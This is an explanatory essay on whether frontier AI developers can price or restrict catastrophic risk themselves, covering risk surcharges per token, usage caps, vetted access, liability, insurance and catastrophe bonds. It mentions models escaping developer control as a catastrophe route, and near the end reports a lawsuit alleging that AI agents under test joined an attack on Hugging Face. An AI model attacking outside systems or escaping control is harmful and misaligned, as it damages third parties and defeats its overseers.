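# Can AI developers internalize catastrophic externalities through their own pricing and deployment choices?

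## What an external cost is and which choices a developer controls

AI developers sometimes build models whose skills are equally useful to defenders and criminals. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital's security staff repair a weakness or help extortionists use it to break in. The developer must decide whom to sell the model to and at what price. In June 2026, Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms at the same price. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which passed requests to a weaker model if its filters flagged them as hacking. Only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could buy Claude Mythos 5, which came without those blocks.

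If such a model helps an attacker shut down a hospital, the attack harms patients who are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. It is an open question whether a developer can take such costs into account through its own choices, and whether competition would undo the effort. The question is most pressing for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

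### External costs and catastrophic risk

An external cost, or externality, is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not involved in it and are not compensated. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an International Monetary Fund primer, gives the example of a homeowner near a factory smokestack. The factory pays for its inputs but not for the harm its smoke does to the homeowner. Its private cost is therefore lower than the social cost, which is the total cost to everyone, and it produces more than it would if it had to pay the full social cost.

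Suppose a factory sells a tonne of its product for $100, spends $90 making it and does $30 of harm to the neighbours. If the factory counts only its own costs, it makes the tonne and earns $10, although the full cost is $120. Internalizing an external cost means making decisions as if one bore that cost, whether or not one is forced to. A factory that did this would make the tonne only if a buyer would pay at least $120, or it would find a cleaner way to make it.

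Activities can also benefit outsiders, which complicates the case of the software flaws. When a defender repairs a widely used program, everyone who relies on it is safer, and most of them pay nothing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on an earlier restricted release, says that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Blocking a model's abilities hinders this kind of work. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were finding that leading models refused a large share of their requests. A developer that counted every effect on outsiders would have reason to keep the model from attackers but also to get it to defenders quickly and cheaply, so selling less is not automatically the responsible choice.

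A catastrophic risk is a small chance of harm too large for the company that caused it to compensate, such as a pandemic or the failure of critical infrastructure. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is lower than "too large to compensate", because some companies could pay a billion-dollar claim. The statute lists three routes to such an incident. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a human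 did it.

Internalizing a catastrophic risk is harder than internalizing smoke, which the neighbours can measure every day. A developer can run a serious risk for years without any harm occurring, and that clean record is little help in judging whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in a million. The external cost is the expected harm, which is the probability of the event multiplied by its size, so two informed people who differ a hundredfold about the probability also differ a hundredfold about the cost. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of harms from AI and of taxes that might address them, calls the probability and expected harm of such events inherently speculative. It adds that the risk imposes costs even if nothing happens, because people live with the fear and spend money on precautions.

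A separate difficulty arises when the harm, *H* dollars, is far larger than *W*, the company's total worth. The owners can lose at most *W*. If the event has probability *p*, a company that considers only its own interest therefore weighs an expected loss of *p* × *W*, while society faces *p* × *H*. Outsiders bear the difference, which is most of the expected harm.

An AI developer has less direct control over harm than a factory owner who decides how much smoke to emit. The developer sells a general tool, and a customer with hidden purposes may do the harm, or the model may do it while acting on its own. Anthropic acknowledges that the same queries can be beneficial from a security professional and dangerous from an attacker. The developer has to guess what its users intend, and it may reasonably question how much of the harm it is responsible for. Faivre and Cen find that when a release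 makes hacking easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and that developers do not fully account for these costs when deciding on release and access.

### Remedies from outside the company

People affected by pollution can sometimes bargain with the polluter. Helbling describes a landlord who pays a factory to pollute less and recovers the money through higher rents. The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase in 1960. Such bargains need clear property rights, low negotiating costs and good information on both sides. A bargain over pandemic risk would have to include everyone alive, so the usual proposals involve a government or a court.

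A corrective tax, as Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, charges a company an amount equal to the harm its activity does to others. The company then cuts back, switches to a less harmful method or raises its price, any of which can reduce the harm. The government has to estimate the harm to set the rate, and for catastrophic risk that estimate is disputed.

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay the victims, and the prospect of paying encourages care beforehand. It is less effective when a company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it could owe. Insurance could make more money available for damages. In the blog post *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, Nottingham reports a law student's proposal that AI companies buy insurance out of their profits. A reader replied that the largest insurers want to stay out of this market because one mistake by an AI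 provider could cause losses for many clients at once.

Regulation directly requires or forbids conduct. Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and requires frontier developers of any size to report serious safety incidents to the state. Large developers that breach these duties or fail to follow their own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor. That maximum is a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that the law uses as a threshold for catastrophe, but the fine is a penalty for breaking the rules, not a substitute for damages.

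Someone outside the company sets the terms of a tax, a liability rule or a regulation. Under voluntary restraint, the developer estimates the harm itself, chooses its own response and can change its mind. The two can overlap. A company may hold back because it expects a lawsuit or a new law, and Anthropic said at the launch of Mythos 5 that it planned to widen access in consultation with the US government.

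### Price, quantity and access

A developer can act on an external cost in three ways: by changing the price, limiting the quantity, or deciding who gets access to which abilities.

Price is the instrument closest to Pigou's tax. A developer could add a risk surcharge equal to the expected external harm of each unit sold, and either keep the money or spend it on reducing the harm. Billing for the surcharge would be easy, since developers can already charge different rates for the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later model, lists double the ordinary price for faster service and a tenth more for processing within the United States. Working out the right surcharge is much harder. A higher price also deters the buyers who gain least from the model, and they may not be the dangerous ones.

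A developer can ration a model by capping how much customers may use, whatever they would pay. A cap can stop one account from running thousands of attacks at once, but it does little to prevent a harm that takes a single good answer. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a cap is meant for safety, because developers also limit use when they run short of computers. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks at first and planned to charge separately for use after that, citing capacity rather than safety as the reason.

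Restricted access means offering a model, or some of its abilities, only to chosen or vetted users. A developer can restrict users by checking their identity and purpose, and restrict abilities with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for requests on dangerous subjects and stop the main model from answering. A trusted access programme combines the two, giving vetted users abilities that are blocked for everyone else. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one called Daybreak for authorized defensive security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues that defenders should have strong tools before attackers use AI at scale. Delay is the extreme form of restricted access, since no outside customer gets the model for a time.

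A developer can loosen one instrument while tightening another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it lowered the price and tightened the safeguards against hacking, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A price cut therefore does not prove that a developer has stopped restraining itself, and a high price is weak evidence of restraint. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives a high list price for Claude Mythos Preview, the model its partners used to hunt for flaws, but also a commitment of up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic kept other people out far more by selecting partners than by charging a high price.

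### How developers charge

Developers sell most access for software builders by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates a token with roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Input tokens are what the customer sends and output tokens are what the model generates, including hidden reasoning that the customer pays for and never sees. Developers quote prices in dollars per million tokens, usually with the input price first, so "$8/$40" means $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out. Leaving aside discounts for repeated text, the bill is

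(input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input price) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output price).

A long programming job, spread over many requests, might require a model to read 10 million tokens and write 1 million. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the job would cost $120. The same number of tokens would cost $1.50 on GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI offered at $0.10/$0.50 in September, and $300 on GPT-6-Cyber, which is priced at $20/$100 and which only vetted defenders may use. These figures assume that each model uses the same number of tokens, but a weaker model may need more for the same job or fail at it. OpenAI's list doesn't explain why the cyber model's price is higher, so it would be wrong to read the difference as a risk surcharge.

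### Three standards for internalizing a risk

People who say that a company has internalized a risk may mean one of three things. Under the counting standard, the company includes the expected harm to outsiders in its decisions, so a higher estimate of the harm would change what it does. This standard is the closest to the economist's definition, and a company can meet it partially, though one that counts only a tenth of the harm still sells too much. Under the sacrifice standard, the company gives up profit it could have earned. Under the outcome standard, total risk in the world falls.

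A company can meet one of these and miss the others. It might count the harm, conclude that the benefits are larger, and keep selling as before, at no loss. It might give up profit for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a shortage of computers. It might also count the harm and give up the sale without reducing the risk, because the customer goes to a competitor. Leakage is the part of the avoided risk that returns in this way. If one developer's restraint removes ten units of risk and nine come back through other suppliers, total risk falls by one unit, however much profit the developer gave up.

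Leakage also makes it unclear what a developer should count. According to the replacement argument, refusing to supply something is pointless because someone else will supply it. A developer who believes this will estimate the harm from its own sales as close to zero. Senate Bill 53 accepts the argument only in part. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a library book. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

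Anthropic's decision about Fable 5 looks different under each standard. The company gave the danger of misuse as its reason for the blocks, which is some evidence that it counted that danger in its decision, although such an announcement is also advertising. The blocks came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions by the company's own early figures, so the lost revenue may have been small, unless the customers affected were security firms with large budgets. Whether attackers ended up with less help depends on what other models they could use. Evidence about voluntary restraint needs judging against all three standards, since meeting one is easy to mistake for meeting the others.

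Four kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. Economic theory can help show when one company's restraint survives competition, but its conclusions depend on its assumptions about rivals and customers. Experiments can isolate how competition or an internal charge affects people's choices, though usually with modest stakes and harms that are little like a pandemic. Studies of other industries involve real money and real harm, but companies that volunteer for restraint probably differ from those that do not. The record of AI developers covers the relevant companies and products, but it is short, much of it comes from the developers themselves, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the restraint. None of these methods can directly measure a fall in catastrophic risk, so on the outcome standard researchers have to rely on signs such as whether attackers found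 another supplier.

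## How large a risk surcharge would be, and what a price cannot do

Of the three instruments a developer controls, only price has a simple rule from economics. Pigou's rule sets the charge on each unit equal to the harm that one more unit does to outsiders. To follow this rule voluntarily, a developer would have to convert a small chance of an enormous loss into a charge per million tokens.

### A surcharge per million tokens

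The calculation divides the expected harm by the quantity sold:

surcharge per million tokens = (added probability of catastrophe × damage) ÷ millions of tokens sold

The added probability is the amount by which a year of the developer's sales raises the chance of a catastrophe.

A hypothetical developer sells 10^15 tokens a year, or a billion units of a million tokens. If those sales add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million and the surcharge is $0.10 per million tokens. If they add a 1% chance of $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion and the surcharge is $100 per million tokens. The long programming job described earlier, which used 11 million tokens and cost $120 on GPT-6.2 Astra, would cost $1.10 more in the first case and $1,100 more in the second. Few customers would pay the larger surcharge, though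 most would ignore the smaller one.

The same invented sales volume gives these surcharges per million tokens:

| Added probability in a year | $1 trillion of damage | $10 trillion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.10 | $1 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 | $100 |

People can compare the damage with past disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. But there is no comparable record for the probability, and the surcharge in the bottom row of the table is ten thousand times the one in the top row.

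Dividing by tokens also assumes that the risk grows in proportion to sales. Some of the risk may come from building the model at all, since thieves could steal it or it could escape during testing. Suppose that all the risk in the $100 case is of this kind, and that the surcharge drives away nine-tenths of the customers. The formula then divides the same $100 billion of expected harm by a tenth as many units and gives a surcharge of $1,000, but the higher charge does not reduce the risk. Because one more token adds no risk, Pigou's rule would set the charge on it at zero. The risk comes from the decision to build the model, which a price per token does not affect. Faivre and Cen raise a similar problem with taxes on tokens, which do not cover training and development. Where a harm is hard to reverse, they favour a charge closer to its source.

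### What published estimates can supply

Existing proposals to charge for AI by the token have aims other than pricing catastrophic risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper on making AI more efficient, describes a "token tax" on AI output as a way to raise revenue and discourage waste. Faivre and Cen give no dollar rate for catastrophic risk, and they accept that a uniform rate on a measurable proxy for harm may be the best approximation a government can manage. Economists have come closer to a number by estimating what society should pay to reduce the risk.

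Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies put on a life when they weigh safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones then models a society that chooses what share of its income, *s*, to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best share satisfies

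*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured as a multiple of yearly consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and the value of life is 180, all deliberately low figures, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

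Jones's main estimate is much higher because it assumes that spending works better. It starts with a 1% risk over ten years, of which precautions could remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. If it is 0.1%, the best share is zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. People who accept the model can therefore still disagree about whether to spend a tenth of GDP or nothing, depending on the inputs they think are right.

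Jones's figure is the amount to spend on making AI safer, taking it as given that companies will develop AI. It is not a surcharge, and the two can move in opposite directions. If safety spending doesn't work, Jones's answer is zero, but under Pigou's rule a risk that no precaution can reduce still calls for a charge equal to the full harm, and the developer should sell less. At the end of the paper, Jones describes the externalities of AI labs' actions as huge and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

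Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a benevolent planner who can eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI by giving up some consumption every year. They find that the planner would give up at least 10%, even on the low risk estimates they associate with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting such dangers. This percentage isn't directly comparable with Jones's, because Jones's society pays to reduce the risk only partially.

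There is a separate dispute about whether very small risks require any compensation. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a physics experiment that opponents feared would destroy the Earth, multiplies $5 million per life by six billion people and gets $30 quadrillion. With that damage and the invented sales volume above, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives a surcharge of $30 per million tokens. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner conjectured that people might demand no compensation for bearing truly minuscule risks. The article disagrees, arguing that a life is worth the same however small the chance of losing it. A developer could set the surcharge for such risks at zero under Posner's conjecture, but not under the article's view.

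Expert estimates of catastrophic risk aren't enough to set a surcharge, because they cover AI as a whole. According to Friedman, the median respondent in a 2023 survey put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A surcharge requires an estimate of the risk that one company's sales add in one year, and there is no accepted method for dividing the total among companies, models and years.

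### Who pays a uniform surcharge

Even a developer that knew the expected harm exactly could not reliably tell dangerous buyers from harmless ones. Suppose, in the $100 example, that one unit in 100,000 carries all the risk. Then 10,000 of the billion units sold account for the entire $100 billion of expected harm. An accurate surcharge would be $10 million on each of those units and nothing on the rest. With a uniform $100 surcharge, harmless users pay 99.999% of the total.

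An extortion gang that needs 10 million tokens would pay an extra $1,000 under the uniform surcharge, whereas the accurate charge would be $100 million. If the gang expects a $1 million ransom, $1,000 is a minor expense. A volunteer who maintains free software might need the same number of tokens to repair the flaw the gang is exploiting, and might well give up rather than pay $1,000. If half the harmless users leave and every attacker stays, the expected harm is unchanged but is spread over about half as many tokens. The surcharge would then have to rise to about $200 per million tokens, which would drive out more harmless users.

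Taxes on other activities have the same weakness. Faivre and Cen point out that a gallon of water does more harm when a data centre draws it in a dry region than in a wet one, so a uniform tax per gallon charges the wrong amount in both. The harm from a given amount of AI use varies far more, since the same model and the same number of tokens can help a hospital's security team or someone attacking the hospital.

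A surcharge would have some effect on attackers whose business depends on volume. A fraudster who sends millions of AI-written messages and earns a fraction of a cent on each might stop if every message cost slightly more. But the extra cost is unlikely to deter a group planning to release a pathogen. The developer could also spend the revenue on defence instead of keeping it, which could reduce the harm without deterring any attackers. Even the $0.10 surcharge would raise $100 million a year if sales did not fall.

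To charge accurately, a developer would have to know which 10,000 units were dangerous, and a developer who knew that would do better to refuse the sales. Setting a good price therefore requires much the same information as restricting access, which is one reason developers worried about misuse might put their effort into vetting users and blocking requests.

### When a limit does better than a price

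A developer that cannot sort its users might still limit how much they use. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a limit does better than a price in the 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*. Weitzman imagines a regulator who must choose one or the other before learning how much people value the activity. If demand turns out higher than expected, a price lets the activity grow, while a limit holds it in place. In the simple version of the model, the expected advantage of a price over a limit is

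σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ 2*c*²

Here *b* is how fast the harm from one more unit rises as use grows, *c* is how fast its value to users falls, and σ² measures the uncertainty about demand. The price does better than the limit when *c* is larger than *b*, and worse when *c* is smaller.

If every token adds the same tiny risk, *b* is zero. A surcharge equal to that risk is right at any level of demand, and a cap would turn away valuable work in a busy year. At the other extreme, suppose a region's emergency services could cope with 100 simultaneous AI-run attacks on hospitals but would collapse at 101. *b* is enormous near that point, and a surcharge based on a slightly mistaken forecast of demand could let through the 101st attack, which would do most of the damage. A limit set safely below 100 would prevent this.

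The case for using a limit rather than a price for catastrophic risk has to rest on harm that rises steeply, not on the fact that nobody knows the probability. In Weitzman's result, a regulator who misjudges the harm will set the price and the limit wrong by the same amount, and the formula contains no term for uncertainty about harm. That uncertainty does matter if surprises about harm tend to coincide with surprises about demand.

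Harm may rise steeply with a model's capability, but there is little evidence that it rises steeply with the number of tokens sold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period that begins with AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the upper half of that capability scale. This is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, developers should limit what a model can do for its users more than how much they use it. For some abilities, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a single complete answer could be enough to enable a catastrophe. The sensible limit for unvetted users is then close to zero, and a limit of zero means restricting access to vetted users.

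A developer can also correct mistakes more easily than Weitzman's regulator. It can watch demand hour by hour and change its prices the next day, so surprises matter less, and so does the choice between a price and a limit. This helps little if the harm happens before the developer can react.

### How much a company can lose

A company can use Pigou's rule to work out what to charge, but the rule gives a profit-seeking owner no reason to charge it. The threat of liability might provide one, but it is weak for the largest harms, because the damages could exceed what the company can pay.

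A company worth $1.75 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can bear at most 17.5% of the loss, so at least $8.25 trillion falls on the victims or on taxpayers. If the chance of the event is 1%, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $17.5 billion. The example assumes sales of a billion units of a million tokens each, so owners who considered only their own loss would add at most $17.50 per unit, instead of the $100 needed to cover the full expected harm.

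The 17.5% is an upper limit. A company's market value mostly reflects investors' expectations of future profits, and those expectations would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when victims were making their claims. Victims would also have to prove that the company's model caused the harm. But the same company could in principle pay many times over for a smaller disaster, such as one as costly as Hurricane Katrina, so liability could work fairly well for harms of that size if courts reliably imposed it.

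Judgment-proofness also affects which precautions are worth taking for the owners. They still have a reason to make a catastrophe less likely, since they would lose everything in it, but little reason to make it smaller. Cutting the damage from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would spare other people $5 trillion, yet the owners would lose their $1.75 trillion either way. Such a company would neglect spending on things like emergency plans and help for victims.

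### The argument that developers would die too

Some people think that judgment-proofness is irrelevant to the worst risk, human extinction, because developers have already internalized that risk. If AI killed everyone, the developers would die too, and a company's limited liability would not protect its founders.

Developers have internalized their own part of the harm. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and owners who care only about their own survival. At the $5 million per life used in *The Black Hole Case*, their deaths would be a loss of $25 billion and the deaths of six billion people a loss of $30 quadrillion, so the developer would count less than a millionth of the harm. Adding the company's entire $1.75 trillion value would raise the share to about 0.006%.

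People accept small risks of death in return for money, which is how economists estimate the value of a life. This weakens a reply that a defender of the argument could make, that the fraction doesn't matter because no amount of money is worth dying for. On Jones's figures, an ordinary American would want about $100,000 to accept a 1% risk of death. A wealthy founder would presumably want far more. But even if the founder's life were valued at $10 billion, the price of a 1% risk would be $100 million, which is small beside a stake of tens of billions of dollars in a successful company. Self-interest may also favour taking the risk, because a founder might hope that AI will help them live longer. Jones mentions his earlier finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

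Even when a catastrophe would harm every developer, each can give too little weight to the danger it creates. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. Each lab considers its own potential loss when deciding how fast to go, but ignores the loss its research might impose on the others. With three equal labs, each counts a third of the industry's loss from the danger it adds. Gan leaves out losses to anyone outside the labs, so each lab would count a far smaller share of the full harm. Models of competition are needed to determine how much this matters when the labs are also racing for a prize.

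Developers' statements about their own choices also give reason for doubt. Amodei leads a frontier developer while publicly giving the 10% to 25% estimate. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, as saying that he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots because of the danger, but then decided it was happening with or without him. Someone who reasons this way can sincerely fear extinction and still believe that his own company adds almost nothing to the risk. Some developers may count much more of the harm because they care about other people, but then the reason is mostly their conscience, not the fact that they would die too. The argument also doesn't apply to a catastrophe that developers would expect to survive, such as an attack on a distant power grid.

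### Insurance

A developer that doubted its own judgment could accept a price set by someone with money at stake, such as an insurer. An insurer takes on part of the loss in return for a premium, and if it charges riskier customers more, the premium works somewhat like a risk surcharge. It can also inspect a developer's safeguards and refuse coverage if the developer neglects them.

Insurance can create moral hazard, which is people's tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced coverage to win customers or encouraged them to hide information. Trout, who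 works at an AI insurance company, thinks insurance could be particularly effective against catastrophic accidents, where ordinary market pressure gives companies too little reason to be careful.

A judgment-proof company has little selfish reason to buy this kind of cover. The company in the example can lose no more than $1.75 trillion, so insurance against the next $8.25 trillion would protect victims at the owners' expense. Trout doesn't expect a suitable market to form without government help. He favours a legal requirement, limited to catastrophic risks, that leads a few major developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement by relying on its own subsidiary as the insurer.

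Insurers may not be willing or able to supply enough cover. In August 2026, they were apparently preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A month later, Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposed four policy measures to build a market for AI insurance. Allen is mainly concerned that a lack of insurance will slow the use of AI, but if insurers withdraw, developers also lose one of the few outside parties that might have told them what their risks cost.

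Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its IPO prospectus. Nolan reports that the company said the cost of a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance had already failed to fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is less than 0.02% of $10 trillion.

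### Catastrophe bonds

Investors as a group have far more money than insurers, and they already take on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI. A developer sets up a separate legal entity that investors put money into, and pays them a high yearly return as long as no defined disaster occurs. If one does, some or all of the investors' money is used to cover the losses, and they don't get it back.

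The proposal sets the price by assuming that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year, then adding four to six times that amount to reward them for bearing a poorly understood risk. Developers would pay the total, 10% to 14% of the money in the fund, every year. Each developer's share would depend on an independent index of its safety practices, with safer developers paying less. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal suggests this might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

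Even $5 billion is only 0.05% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. A payment of $10 million, spread over the billion units in the earlier example, would add one cent per million tokens. That would be a high price for the small part of the harm the bonds covered, and the rest would remain unpriced. The assumed 2% loss rate also brings back the original problem, because it is a guess about a probability with no track record. Trading might improve the guess, because investors who thought it wrong could profit by trading against it. But they would have no reason to price in human extinction, because no investor would be alive to lose money by ignoring it.

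Defining the disaster is a practical obstacle. If the bond pays out only after a court awards damages, victims could wait for years. If it pays out after some measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources without permission, the money arrives quickly, but the parties must choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. A payout based on losses across the whole industry avoids arguments over which company was to blame, but it also weakens each company's reason to be careful. A serious AI disaster would also probably push down AI companies' share prices, so the bonds would fail just when many investors were already losing money. AI Frontiers' article suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. It adds that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the risk is higher than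 developers assume. A lack of buyers might equally mean that investors did not know how to judge the risk.

### Liability shared among rivals

Friedman proposes that frontier developers insure one another through shared residual liability. A developer that causes a catastrophe pays first, and the others together pay what it cannot. Each developer's share depends on its estimated risk, calculated with a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue from AI. The idea comes from the state funds that pay policyholders' claims when an insurance company fails. Friedman expects developers to watch each other more closely, share safety tools and perhaps agree on common standards, because any of them might have to pay for another's mistake.

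More money would be available for victims, but perhaps still not enough. Five companies worth $1.75 trillion each would together be worth $8.75 trillion, less than the $10 trillion of damage in the example, and a catastrophe would probably reduce the value of all five. The formula for sharing the bill could also give developers poor incentives, because a company that uses a lot of computing power would owe more than a smaller, more reckless rival even if it were the most careful of the group.

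Friedman gives most attention to the objection that companies will be less careful if their rivals will pay part of the damages. His main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own means, so that it gains nothing from their help. But he notes that a company that fails this way might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might pass to a less scrupulous owner. Rivals could instead pay earlier, as loans that the responsible company must repay. He also argues that the moral hazard already exists under present law, where the public bears whatever damages a company cannot pay. Making rivals pay would at least put that cost on companies with the knowledge to reduce the risk.

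Developers could adopt part of this scheme by choice. Friedman notes that many of the largest US law firms, which compete fiercely, jointly own insurers that cover their members. AI developers could form a similar mutual and set each member's contribution according to its safety practices. The full scheme needs a statute and courts that regularly find developers liable, because otherwise rivals would not fear having to pay.

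### A price set by a court

A court may soon decide what one developer should pay. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to his press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the attack, which lasted more than two days and was one of at least 80 incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He argues that this conduct created a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered or interfered with the public at large, and broke the state's unfair competition law. The release makes the almost Pigouvian argument that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

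The release does not specify a sum. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and said it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

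A surcharge on tokens would not have prevented this attack, which came from OpenAI's own testing rather than a customer's use. The remedy Bonta seeks, which takes away the profit from a risky practice, could reach such conduct. A judge would have to estimate what the company gained, which is difficult, but would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the hardest part of Pigou's calculation. If developers expected courts to do this consistently, cutting corners in testing would no longer be profitable. The amount taken would still not be tied to the harm, since a practice that earned $10 million could have exposed the public to a loss of billions. A court also can't act until it learns of the conduct, and its order is worth little if the company has already caused more damage than it can pay for.

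## What economic theory says competition does to a company that holds back

A developer could add a surcharge for the risks it creates without waiting for a court to put a price on them, but its customers could then buy from a rival. Economists have studied this problem in markets for shoes and coffee and in models of an AI race, and they disagree about how much restraint competition allows.

### A surcharge when there is a rival

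Suppose two developers, A and B, each charge $20 per million tokens, which cost $15 to supply. They share 100 customers, who each buy a million tokens. A then adds a $4 risk surcharge and spends it on protecting outsiders, so it still earns $5 per sale, while B changes nothing.

Who stays with A depends on how different the two products are. If they are very different, the most loyal customers on each side might pay up to $40 extra for their favourite, with everyone else falling evenly in between. A loses only the customers whose preference for its product is worth less than $4 to them, and keeps 45 of its original 50. As the products become closer substitutes, the same surcharge drives more customers away:

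| Most that any customer would pay extra for a favourite | A's customers | B's customers | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 45 | 55 | $225 | $275 |
| $10 | 30 | 70 | $150 | $350 |
| $5 | 10 | 90 | $50 | $450 |
| $4 or less | 0 | 100 | $0 | $500 |

Before the surcharge, each developer earned $250. B might do even better by raising its own price. In the $10 row, B would keep 60 customers at $22 and earn $420, and A would have 40 customers instead of 30. A rival pursuing its own profit can therefore reduce what a company loses by holding back. But if the products were identical, B could charge $23.99 and still take every customer.

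### How much of the risk comes back

A's lost sales say little about risk, because most customers are harmless. Leakage depends only on the dangerous ones:

net risk avoided = own risk removed × (1 − leakage)

leakage = share of dangerous use that moves × relative riskiness of the substitute

Relative riskiness compares the harm expected from the same use on the two products. Suppose A's dangerous users create 100 units of risk, and A refuses them all. 60% of this use moves to B, whose product is twice as risky because it has weaker safeguards. Leakage is 0.6 × 2, or 120%. A has removed 100 units of risk but B has added 120, so total risk from these users rises by 20%. If B's model were only half as useful to an attacker as A's, leakage would be 30% and the risk would fall by 70%.

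The formula leaves out slower effects. B may use the revenue it gains from A to build its next model, which could be more dangerous than anything A would have built.

### What a delay is worth

Even if all the dangerous use eventually moves to a rival, restraint can do some good in the meantime. Suppose a new model would reveal 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who had the model could repair 100 a month. If A sells to everyone at once, attackers can start looking for all 1,000. If A sells only to defenders, and B releases an equally capable model to everyone six months later, every attacker whom A refused can go to B, but only 400 flaws will be left to find. OpenAI's case for Daybreak rests on the same idea.

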